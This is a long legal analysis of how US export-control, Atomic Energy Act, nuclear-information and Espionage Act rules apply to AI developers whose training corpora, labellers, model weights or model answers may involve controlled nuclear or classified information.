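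The same parts would suit a filtering project. The developer would screen reviewers before giving them access to the folder and keep the folder apart from the rest of the corpus, encrypted and on American servers. Reviewers would work where other staff can't see them, or at least can't see their screens. The log would record who opened which document, so that if the developer gave a foreign employee access by mistake, it could find out what that person had read. Training would need to cover conversation as well as files, because a reviewer can release technology by describing a document aloud.

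Even with a plan in place, if a foreign reviewer needs a licence to read a document, the developer has to get the licence or give the document to somebody else. The developer also can't write a very useful plan without some idea of which documents are controlled, and an expert has to spend time judging each one. The simplest approach is to treat everything in the folder as controlled and let only US persons read it. This wastes some effort on published papers, but the folder is small.

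### Hiring by citizenship

Advertising the reviewing jobs to US citizens only can violate anti-discrimination law. Steptoe warns of this risk for any job that involves controlled items and is restricted solely by citizenship or national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. It makes an exception where another law requires the discrimination, but the export rules don't require it here, because none of these people is a foreign person.

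In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay a $132,000 civil penalty to settle a Justice Department claim over how it staffed a document-review project, work much like labelling. The project involved ITAR data, and the firm had assigned only US citizens with no second citizenship, mistakenly believing that the ITAR required this.

General Motors paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export-control check with the check every employer makes on whether a new hire may work in the United States, and had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. The department also sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had cited export control to discourage refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, but moved to drop the case in 2025.

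These sums are small next to the maximum civil penalty for a single ITAR violation, about $1.27 million, so a nervous employer may prefer to exclude too many people. It can avoid both risks by advertising that the job requires a US person as the export rules define the term, and by asking every candidate the same question about whether they fit that definition, separately from the work-eligibility check. It may turn down someone on a work visa if the job would need a licence that the company doesn't have. Both export regimes allow an American citizen born in China to read the whole folder, and the company may not turn her down because of her birthplace.

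## Is nuclear weapons information in a corpus secret by law even when it came from public sources?

Text about designing a nuclear weapon can be secret by law, as Restricted Data, even if its author used only library books, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has no exemption for public information like the ones in the export rules. An American without authorisation has no more right to Restricted Data than a foreigner does.

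Most nuclear writing on the web is not secret by law, because it deals with subjects that the government treats as unclassified. A developer that scrapes text in bulk is also unlikely to have the state of mind that the Act's main offences require. The developer takes a greater risk when its model answers questions about weapons, or when it publishes the model's weights.

### What counts as Restricted Data

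The Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2014(y)) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved into another category. The definition does not depend on who wrote the data, where they got it or how many people already have it.

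The legal definition of an atomic weapon excludes the missile or aircraft that carries it, if the two can be separated. A missile manual in the corpus therefore usually falls under export-control law.

Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from its creation, a rule known as the "born secret" doctrine. Quist traces the doctrine to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his book on security classification. The Act's first draft would have left basic science free and controlled only related technical information, but Congress couldn't find a workable line between the two and controlled nearly everything. The 1954 Act kept the doctrine but made declassification easier, partly so that companies could build power reactors.

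Quist adds that the Act implicitly covers information from other countries' nuclear programmes. In theory, a Russian paper in the corpus could be secret under American law even if no American has ever read it.

Taken literally, the definition would cover a school lesson on how a nuclear power station works. The Energy Department narrows it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2026), known as Part 1045. The department presumes that basic physics and chemistry, most civilian reactor technology, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified. It presumes that detailed weapon designs, even for retired weapons, and the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified. The department can depart from these presumptions.

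Under these rules, public availability can weigh against classifying new information. The department must consider whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would make the system look foolish. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the department must not classify the information. But a leak does not automatically declassify anything, so a weapons design that a crawler finds on an open page may still be classified.

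Part 1045 would expire five years after 13 July 2026 under a Department of Energy (2026) rule, unless the Secretary of Energy extends it. The rule was to take effect on that date unless it drew significant objections. Expiry wouldn't release any secrets, because the definition is in the Act itself, but it would remove the published presumptions that help outsiders guess what is secret.

### What the offences require

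The Act distinguishes its information offences by what a person does with Restricted Data and by their state of mind. The U.S. Code sections *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data* contain the wording.

| Section of title 42 | Who it covers | Act | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Communicating it to anyone | Intent to injure the US or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life |
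| 2274(b) | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Communicating it to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | 10 years |
| 2275 | Anyone | Acquiring it or trying to | Intent to injure the US or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life |
| 2277 | Current and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, the staff of those contractors and licensees, and anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data | Communicating it to an unauthorised person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorised | Fine of $12,500 |

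Section 2275 requires intent, so "reason to believe" is not enough, and scraping in bulk is weak evidence of that intent. None of the four provisions punishes possession alone, although Quist notes that a person without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to keep it.

Passing a document to a colleague during labelling is communication, even if both people are American. Someone who passes it on so that the company can delete it has little reason to think it will be used against the United States, so section 2274 is unlikely to apply.

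Section 2277 is a closer fit because it applies even when no harm is expected. It covers contractors of any federal agency, and it isn't limited to nuclear contracts or to information obtained through them. Several large AI developers have sold services to the government. If a reviewer at one of them recognised a page as Restricted Data and forwarded it to an uncleared colleague, the section would arguably apply. The penalty is small, but a company that depends on government work might worry about a conviction.

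Nobody receives information during a training run, so only moving the corpus could count as communication. Copying it to a cloud provider transmits it to a company, which counts as a person under the Act, but the developer would be liable only if it had one of the mental states in the table.

When a model gives a user Restricted Data, the developer has plausibly communicated that data through the model. Section 2274 covers anyone with control over information "involving or incorporating" the data, and a company controls its own model. Prosecutors would still have to show at least that the developer had reason to believe someone "will" use the data to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, which is harder than showing that someone could.

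The words "any foreign nation" make prosecution easier because they include allies and don't require any injury to the United States. A developer that offers its model worldwide can hardly claim that it expected only Americans to ask for such information. A developer that left its model running after testers showed that the model gives detailed weapon designs on request would face much greater legal risk than one that didn't know its model would do this.

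According to the U.S. Code, only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act, so a state or an injured person can't sue under it. Prosecutors have ten years to charge someone with communicating or acquiring the data, twice the usual federal limit.

The government can also act before a violation happens, because Section 2280 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to engage" in one. The section sets no mental state of its own, but the planned act must be a violation, so the government would normally need to show the mental element of the underlying offence. The government can help create that element by warning a company. Once the Energy Department tells the company that a particular answer contains weapons data useful to foreign governments, the company has reason to believe it.

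### The Progressive case

The government used the injunction power against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson's Princeton University post on how the Act might apply to language models, recounts the case. Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine planned to publish his article as "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it". The department saw a draft, told the editors that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

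The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information, which any diligent person could have collected. The government replied that this didn't matter, because the danger came from "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On that theory, an article can be secret even if everything its author read was public.

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some reluctance. He accepted that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get there faster. Courts are usually very hostile to orders that stop publication in advance, but he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war, while wrongly ruling against the magazine would curtail its freedom to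 publish.

During the case, a researcher for the defence found a weapons report on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

The government dropped the lawsuit that September, after a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter with much the same information as the article. A federal appeals court had heard arguments but never ruled. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

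The decision is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's preliminary ruling and binds no other court. According to Quist, the case is also the only time the government has gone to court against an uncooperative private party over Restricted Data.

Commentators also disagree about what kind of information was at stake in the Progressive case, and no court ever reached a final judgment on it. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, treats the case as a dispute over information that the government had already generated and classified, as opposed to a new invention. If that is right, the case supports secrecy more strongly when someone works out an existing government secret from public clues than when someone has an idea that the government never had.

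A general scrape is more like the library Morland might have used than like his article. A folder of weapons documents collected to build a filter is closer to the article, and so is a model's answer that joins scattered facts into an explanation.

Part 1045 now explicitly allows trained officials to classify material if unclassified facts "when combined in a specific way result in a classified statement", or if the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large collection adds enough value. A compilation that the ITAR and the EAR don't control could therefore still be secret under the Atomic Energy Act.

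### Private work the government called secret

Most people the government has approached about Restricted Data have cooperated. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, asked *Scientific American* to cut sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist reports that the magazine deleted the sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they stopped.

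On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. Quist calls this the first classification of private information under rules the department issued in 1998. Secrecy News had called it the first ever, but published a correction after a serving official recalled an earlier case involving a similar laser technology and a former official recalled another from the early 1970s at a company called KMS Fusion.

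These technologies were new, so they are better evidence than the Progressive case that the government will treat a private invention as secret. But the inventors were specialists who knew that they were working on nuclear technology. In 1972 the commission had published a notice telling anyone working on isotope separation to contact it once a method had been shown to work. Quist says that such research is classified only once it is partly developed. A developer that trains a general model on web pages gets no comparable warning about which of those pages, if any, the government cares about.

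A student's paper is a closer analogy. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton physics undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. They don't say who decided this or on what grounds, so the example is better evidence that public sources can lead to a sensitive design than of how the law works.

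The born-secret doctrine is difficult to reconcile with the rules on who decides what is classified. Under Part 1045, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, can't delegate the decision, and must announce it in the Federal Register without giving details. If the information is already secret when it is created, it is hard to see what their decision adds.

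The government could answer that the decision only confirms a status the Act had already created, and that a regulation can't narrow a statute. Quist makes a similar argument about other parts of the department's rules, which he thinks may give officials more discretion than the Act allows. A developer could reply that the department wrote a procedure for private information and should follow it before accusing anyone of a crime. The developer's position seems fairer, since nobody can obey a secrecy order that doesn't exist yet, but the text of the Act supports the government's.

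### Why a developer can't simply ask

A developer that finds a worrying page might want a weapons expert to say whether it is accurate or classified. The Energy Department's no-comment policy bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the classification status or technical accuracy of such material in the open literature. Part 1045 explains that a comment can do more damage than the page itself by showing readers which of the many claims on the web are true.

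The policy makes it harder to build a filter, because a cleared expert who labels one document dangerous and another harmless is commenting on public material. A developer may therefore have to rely on uncleared reviewers, who can only guess at what is secret. (Nuclear agencies have contributed their knowledge in another way, by helping to build an output classifier.) The same problem affects the model's answers, since a developer often can't tell whether a detailed answer about weapons is correct or invented.

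Part 1045 requires any person who "generates or possesses" material that potentially contains Restricted Data to have the department review it before releasing it to the public. The rule covers electronic data in any form. Read literally, it could apply to a developer that publishes a training corpus, and perhaps to one that publishes weights.

The word "potentially" makes it hard for a developer to know when this duty begins, and the consequences of ignoring it are mild. Violations of Part 1045 other than misclassifying information may lead only to administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand or suspension. These sanctions make sense for a government employee but not for a company with no government work. The criminal offences would still apply separately.

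### Could a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to language models. They write that an answer containing instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model derived the instructions entirely from public sources. They see a "high chance" of liability in that case.

The definition and the Progressive case support the view that such an answer could be secret. The argument for liability is weaker, because secrecy is only one element of the offence. The developer must also have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a single answer to an anonymous user may not give the developer that reason.

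They also distinguish between open and closed models. If a developer publishes weights from which anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets, the weights, or at least the portion that holds the information, might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers are secret.

The distinction between open and closed models is more useful for determining who has communicated what than for determining whether the information is secret. A secret document is still secret when it is in a locked safe, so a closed model that contains Restricted Data should have the same status as an open one. Publishing the weights makes everything in them available to everyone, whereas a closed model communicates only what it outputs to each user. The secret portion is also hard to separate out, because what a model learns is generally spread across many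 weights.

It is uncertain whether weights can contain Restricted Data. Section 2274's list of things that may incorporate it includes a "model", though in 1954 Congress presumably meant a physical one. Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information, in physical or electronic form. That definition would fit weights that reliably reproduce a secret design. It fits less well if the weights produce one only after an expert has asked the right series of questions, since the expert may be supplying much of the information.

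Zhang and Henderson argue that developers' warnings about their own models could help prove scienter. They quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that the industry was substantially closer to real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. They also read Judge Warren as inferring the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article, without separately examining what the editors thought. Under that approach, a developer that had publicly predicted the danger would find it hard to deny that it had reason to expect it.

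However, a general prediction doesn't prove much about a particular answer. The offence concerns "such data", meaning the Restricted Data that the defendant communicated, and a company can believe that future models may be dangerous without believing that today's model reveals a weapon design. Warren was also deciding whether to issue a temporary order, not whether to convict, and the government had told *The Progressive* exactly what it objected to. A test report showing that a specific model gives specific dangerous answers would be much stronger evidence than a blog post about the industry.

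Their approach could also discourage developers from testing for nuclear risks or publishing the results. Staying silent wouldn't necessarily protect a company, though, because "reason to believe" can depend on the facts it had as well as on what it said about them. A company that found a problem, fixed it and published a warning would also have good evidence that it didn't expect anyone to misuse the model.

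Zhang and Henderson also suggest that the Act may override state rules on nuclear information from AI, such as parts of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They say that the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws. But section 2279 of the U.S. Code provides that the sections on Restricted Data offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". A court might read "other laws" to mean only federal laws. Even so, the sentence looks a lot like a savings clause, and Zhang and Henderson need to address it.

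Zhang and Henderson cite no case in which the government has used the Act against a model or its developer. The government could still have intervened without going to court, because it has usually got what it wanted on Restricted Data by asking, and a developer that quietly changed a model at the Energy Department's request would leave no court record. Without a case, though, no judge has tested whether weights can be Restricted Data or whether an automated answer counts as communication.

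If the government did go to court, it would have the strongest reason to do so before a developer published a model's weights. It could then seek an injunction without convicting anyone, and it would still have something to protect. Once thousands of people had copied the weights, an order against the developer would achieve as little as the order against *The Progressive* did after the newspaper printed the letter.

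## What do the rules on unclassified nuclear information require?

The rules on unclassified nuclear information require little of a developer that trains on public text, but much more of one that works with a reactor company's private files. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) is the government's own sensitive information about its nuclear weapons work. Safeguards Information concerns security at civilian nuclear sites. Part 810 limits the help Americans may give to foreign nuclear programmes, and is the most likely of the three to apply to an AI project.

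### What makes a document UCNI

The UCNI statute, in the U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021), directs the Secretary of Energy to prohibit the unauthorised dissemination of unclassified information about:

- the design of facilities that produce or use nuclear material
- security measures for those facilities, and for nuclear material inside them or in transit
- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, if the information was once Restricted Data and the government has since declassified it

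A report on an old weapon can therefore lose its classification and still be restricted.

The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022) sets out the regulations' further conditions. The government must own the information, or have produced, commissioned or otherwise controlled it. The information must concern defence programmes, which excludes the design of a commercial power station. Its spread must be likely to do serious harm by significantly raising the chance that someone will illegally make a nuclear weapon or steal, divert or sabotage nuclear material or facilities. Basic science is exempt. An outsider who works out something new from library books hasn't created UCNI, although she might have created Restricted Data.

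A trained reviewing official compares a document with written guidance to decide whether it meets these conditions. If it does, the official has it marked on the front and at the bottom of its pages. To read it, a person must need it for official duties or other government-authorised work, and must usually belong to a listed group, such as federal employees, contractors' staff or members of organisations with formal government agreements. Some foreign nationals qualify. Anyone else can apply for limited access, and the department has 30 days to decide.

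An AI developer's ordinary labelling contractor would not qualify for access to Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI). A developer working with a national laboratory under a formal agreement might, but it would then have to lock up marked documents, encrypt UCNI when sending it, and process it only on computers that meet federal security standards.

A civil penalty for spreading UCNI requires at least carelessness, because the regulations define unauthorised dissemination as an "intentional or negligent" transfer. A developer that took reasonable care would therefore have a defence.

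### A scraped document without its markings

A developer might find a report in its corpus that describes the layout of a government plutonium facility but has no UCNI marking. An official may never have reviewed the report, or the software that converted it to plain text may have dropped the cover page and footers that carried the marking.

In most cases the rules require nothing of the developer, because a document that is already widely available cannot be controlled as unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI). A reviewing official must first check whether people can find the document in a public library, or on the internet "using readily available search methods". This test is much clearer than the ITAR's treatment of websites, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone had permission to post the document.

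The exclusion has gaps. It may not cover a file that no search engine lists but that a crawler can reach on a badly configured server. It also depends on whether a document is widely available now, so if the government takes a page down, a copy that survives in a corpus might become controllable. And it applies only to the document, so the department can still control the same information in another document that isn't widely available.

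If the report falls into one of these gaps, the missing marking frees the developer from only some of the rules. The duties on locked storage and destruction apply to documents "marked as containing UCNI", but the ban on dissemination covers the information itself. A labeller who recognised that the report contained UCNI and emailed it to a contractor could still violate the ban.

Anyone who has a document they think may contain UCNI must also send it to a reviewing official before filing it or passing it outside their organisation. It is less certain whether this binds a company with no nuclear contracts. The regulations apply to anyone who "gains unauthorized access", which arguably includes a company whose crawler copied an unlisted file, but the drafters were probably thinking of people who knew what they were taking.

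The secretary can order a person to correct an act or omission that creates a risk of unauthorised disclosure, even if the department hasn't proved a violation. Ignoring the order can lead to a civil penalty. A developer that received such an order would probably have to delete the file. It would do better to delete it sooner, or to ask for a review if it wants to keep it.

### Security information from civilian plants

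The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, protects a separate category called Safeguards Information. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* subchapter, covers information that specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed security measures, or its procedures for controlling and accounting for nuclear material. A power station's guard plan could qualify, but a general article about reactor security would not. The UCNI rules exempt anything the commission controls this way.

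Licensees write most of this information, but the commission's rule, 10 CFR 73.21, also requires any other person who acquires it to protect it. A developer that recognised a plant's guard plan in its corpus should therefore keep it away from labellers and remove it.

### How Part 810 works

Part 810 is based on section 57b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act, which, according to Department of Energy (2019) training slides, prohibits direct or indirect participation in producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. The department's *Part 810 Conference* page adds that the secretary needs the State Department's agreement and must consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the NRC.

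Ordinary power stations come under the ban because their spent fuel contains plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, the rules cover enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication, reactor parts inside or attached to the vessel, and equipment that controls the reactor's power or handles its primary coolant. They don't cover uranium mining, fusion reactors or a power station's diesel generators.

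Part 810 defines technology to include "assistance" as well as technical data, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) points out. In another set of training slides, the Department of Energy (2018) warned that teaching people to use manuals they already have can count as assistance. This is relevant to companies that sell chatbots, since users often ask chatbots to explain documents they already have.

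The secretary gives permission in two ways. A general authorisation covers a category of transfers in advance, and the exporter usually only has to report the transfer within 30 days of starting. A specific authorisation requires an application and a decision on that case. The Department of Energy (2026) added Thailand to the list of generally authorised destinations in April 2026, bringing the total to 51.

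| Transfer | Authorisation needed |
|---|---|
| Commercial reactor design to a company in France | General |
| Reactor operating data to a Canadian employee in the United States | General |
| Commercial reactor design to a company in China | Specific |
| Enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country | Specific |

Part 810 treats sharing technology with a foreign employee as a deemed export and exempts the same groups as the other export rules. For everyone else, the department considers every current citizenship and permanent residency, but usually disregards a citizenship the person has formally renounced. A general authorisation also covers some employees from unlisted countries, but only if they have unescorted access to an NRC-licensed plant, which an engineer at an AI company wouldn't normally have.

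The department writes that Part 810 applies once a foreign engineer has "physical or electronic access" to reactor design information as part of the job. Hiring the engineer doesn't trigger the rules by itself. The access standard seems stricter than the EAR's rule on releases.

### Public information and research

Part 810 exempts information that is published or available to the public without restriction. The exemption covers documents in the NRC's public databases, which contain a great deal of information about reactor engineering.

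In its 2018 slides, the department wrote that it did not consider information available only through search engines or Wikipedia to be "public". It reasoned that few people would base significant work on information from unknown sources. Taken literally, this position would mean that the exemption doesn't cover much of a web corpus. Morgan Lewis replied that the statement contradicts the regulation, because anything a public search engine can find is publicly available by definition. The firm thought the department meant to warn consultants who add their own expertise to a public document.

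Morgan Lewis has the better argument, because the exemption depends on whether people can get the information, not whether they would trust it. The department's questions and answers also state that such guidance doesn't bind it unless its General Counsel issues the interpretation in writing or the secretary authorises it.

The warning about added expertise is harder to dismiss, because a model's answer can combine published facts into an explanation that nobody has published. The department says that analysis of public information may be covered if the analysis itself isn't public, though it was answering a question about a company planning a seminar for a foreign customer.

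Part 810 also exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exemption is narrower than the EAR's. If a corporate sponsor can review the results and remove its trade secrets before publication, the work is subject to Part 810. This affects a university that trains a model on unpublished research data for a reactor company.

### A general model and a reactor vendor's model

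A developer that trains a general model on public reactor literature, including textbooks, journal articles and NRC filings, can copy the corpus to a data centre abroad and let foreign engineers read it, because all of it is publicly available. When a user in another country asks the model how a pressurised-water reactor controls its power, the answer repeats the textbook explanation.

The remaining risk is that a model produces unpublished analysis. If an engineer at a foreign nuclear agency asked it to adapt a published fuel design to a particular reactor, the answer might contain technical work that appears nowhere else. The developer could argue that the analysis is open to everyone because the model is, but each answer goes to only one user. No one at the company would have intended to help, but that might not protect it, since Steptoe's *Critical US Export Controls For Civil Nuclear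 Power Projects* describes civil liability under the nuclear export rules as strict. Still, the department would have to stretch its guidance on seminars to cover a general chatbot. It would have an easier case against a developer that sold a tailored service to a foreign enrichment programme.

Suppose an American reactor vendor hires a developer to fine-tune a model (train it further) on proprietary files about reactor cores and fuel. The vendor wants to give access to the model to its engineers in France and China and to a Chinese engineer at its American headquarters.

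Handing the files to the developer isn't a Part 810 transfer if only US persons can see them. An authorisation would need to cover any foreign engineer at the developer who could open the files.

The main problem is access by the vendor's foreign engineers. The files are unpublished and describe equipment that Part 810 covers, so an answer that reveals a design detail is plausibly a transfer of technology, and one that explains how to apply it is plausibly assistance. A general authorisation would cover transfers to a French citizen in France, but the vendor would have to report them. Transfers to both Chinese engineers would need specific authorisation, even though one works in the United States. If the files also described enrichment, transfers to the French engineer would need it too.

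The vendor's model is therefore the one likely to fall under Part 810. The vendor is giving particular foreign engineers information they couldn't get from the public literature, and it built the model for that purpose. It could reduce the problem by giving users without authorisation a separate model fine-tuned on public documents. Instructing a single model to withhold the controlled details would be riskier, because a user might get them anyway.

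The vendor, rather than the developer, would probably need the authorisation. In an example from Morgan Lewis, a consultant in Ohio advises a Texas company that builds the advice into reactor software for Saudi Arabia, and the Texas company needs the authorisation. But a consultant who deals directly with the foreign customer must also be covered. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and answers the foreign engineers' questions looks more like that consultant.

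According to Pillsbury's *DOE Issues Final Rule On Part 810 Civil Penalties*, the Department of Energy refused to exempt inadvertent violations from penalties but said it would consider culpability when setting the amount. The department also encourages companies to report their own violations within 30 days of discovering them.

### Energy Department guidance on AI tools

The Department of Energy's main recent policy on AI, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the department's own use of these tools. It requires staff and contractors to follow the markings on any data they use to train a model or put in a prompt. It also warns that a tool may produce controlled information, which staff must handle as a data spill. The department evidently thinks a tool's answer can contain restricted information, as a document can, but the policy is internal and does not interpret Part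 810.

Neither this policy nor the department's published questions and answers explain when a model's answer to a foreign engineer becomes a transfer. The question now has practical relevance for the nuclear industry. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had worked with two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar to demonstrate AI tools for reactor licensing.

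A vendor can ask the department for an advisory opinion on its own project, which normally takes about 30 days. For an answer that binds the department, it has to ask the General Counsel.

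## What follows if leaked classified documents are in the corpus?

A leaked document stays classified even when anyone can read it online, but a developer that scraped it in bulk without noticing is very unlikely to have committed a crime. The legal risk rises once somebody at the company recognises the document or the government points it out, because the Espionage Act punishes wilfully keeping defence information. By then the developer may already have trained a model on the document, and there is no accepted procedure for removing a secret from a model's weights.

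### Why a leak doesn't end secrecy

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, governs most classified information apart from Restricted Data. It allows officials to classify information on subjects such as weapons systems and military plans if disclosure could damage national security. Under the order, classified information "shall not be declassified automatically as a result of any unauthorized disclosure".

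The order is still in force. The National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, applied it in a notice of 17 August on declassification appeals (ISOO, 2026). The notice also shows why a developer can't rely on classification markings. An appeals panel can declassify a document and post its decision publicly, but a copy scraped years earlier will still be marked "SECRET".

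The order's rules on storing and handling secrets bind government staff and contractors. A company with no government work has no duties under these rules, so its legal risk comes mainly from criminal law.

### What audits of web text have found

No published audit appears to have searched a web-scale corpus for classified documents. Leaked files are probably in some corpora because people have reposted them so widely, but nobody outside the developers can say how many.

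*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a cleaned scrape of 365 million web documents, and found text from .mil, the domain reserved for the US military. The crawler evidently didn't avoid military sites, but most of what the military posts there is meant for the public.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) provides the closest thing to direct evidence. It reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could be made to reproduce 604 pieces of its training text. The model had also memorised several web addresses from a political figure's leaked emails, even though only one training document contained those addresses. The emails weren't classified, but a classified file could reach a corpus the same way if someone posted it and a crawler copied the page.

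Researchers can easily find some kinds of secrets in a corpus. ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found* describes a scan of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind C4 and many other corpora, that turned up 11,908 working credentials. Access keys have recognisable formats, so a program can search for them and then test whether they still work. There is no similar test for whether a page marked "SECRET" is still classified, declassified or part of a novel.

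Leaked documents also circulate as research data. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) trained programs to sort leaked US diplomatic cables into sensitive and non-sensitive, using the original markings as the correct answers. The researchers first deleted phrases that gave the answer away, such as sentences stating that a cable was secret, and the programs still did substantially better than a baseline that used only document length. However, the sensitive group included cables marked "limited official use", which isn't a classification level, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the programs can find classified text. A developer that collects research datasets could take in cables like these without crawling the original leak.

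Other leaks are less likely to end up in a text corpus. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the secret assessments of the war in Ukraine that circulated in online chat rooms in early 2023. Many of those files were photographs of paper documents. A crawler that collects only text would miss them, but it would pick up news stories that quoted them.

Outsiders can't check for leaked classified documents themselves, because most developers don't release their corpora. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclosed about 41 models, notes that access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee access to its training data. Meta listed the sources and proportions for its first Llama model but has been much vaguer about later ones. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes a hypothetical model that infers a true classified fact from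 many documents, and calls for further analysis of how likely this is. Analysis is also still needed of how likely a model is to copy a secret directly from its training data.

### What the Espionage Act punishes

No single statute bans every disclosure of classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Georgetown Law notes that the Espionage Act's central provision, which protects national defence information, never uses the word "classified", because Congress wrote it before the classification system existed. *What is national defense information*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, identifies one exception, a 1951 amendment that refers to classified communications intelligence and is now section 798 in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship*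 (2020) chapter.

| Section of title 18 | Act | Mental state | Where a developer might meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793(b) | Copying or obtaining a defence document | Purpose of getting defence information, with intent or reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Crawling |
| 793(c) | Receiving a defence document from any source | Purpose of getting defence information, and knowledge or reason to believe that someone broke the Act to obtain or pass on the document | Crawling a known leak |
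| 793(e) | Communicating defence information to someone not entitled to it, or keeping it and failing to hand it to an entitled official | Wilful; for information not in a document, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | Storage, labelling and answers |
| 798 | Disclosing, publishing or harmfully using classified information on codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | Answers and publication |

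Section 793(e) is the most relevant to a corpus because it covers people who were never authorised to have the information. Section 798 doesn't punish possession. It mostly concerns codes and eavesdropping, but it would cover a report on a foreign missile programme if the information came from intercepted messages.

The term "national defence information" is broad. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court said it covered the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". According to the Congressional Research Service, a document can qualify without a classification marking. Prosecutors must show that disclosure would be at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government, and the jury decides whether they have.

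A developer would have a poor argument that a leaked document is no longer national defence information because it is on the open web. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), a federal appeals court held that leaks don't make official information public for this purpose, and that the information has to be lawfully available. The argument is good for a report assembled from official publications, because in *United States v. Heine* (1945) another federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from lawfully available sources.

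### Cases against people who didn't leak

The government has mostly used the Act against officials who leaked and spies who recruited them. As of 2017, it had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, a later edition of the same report, adds the cases of Reality Winner, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira, who all obtained their material through government or contractor jobs.

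The AIPAC case is an exception. In 2005 prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists at the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, with conspiring to pass on defence information they had heard from officials, including a Pentagon analyst. Neither lobbyist had a clearance or worked for the government. Judge T. S. Ellis refused to dismiss the charges in 2006, holding that the Espionage Act applies to outsiders. But he required prosecutors to prove the two men knew that the information was closely held and potentially damaging, and that passing it on was unlawful. Because the men had received the information orally, prosecutors would also have had to show that they acted in bad faith, with reason to believe the disclosure could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The government dropped the case in 2009.

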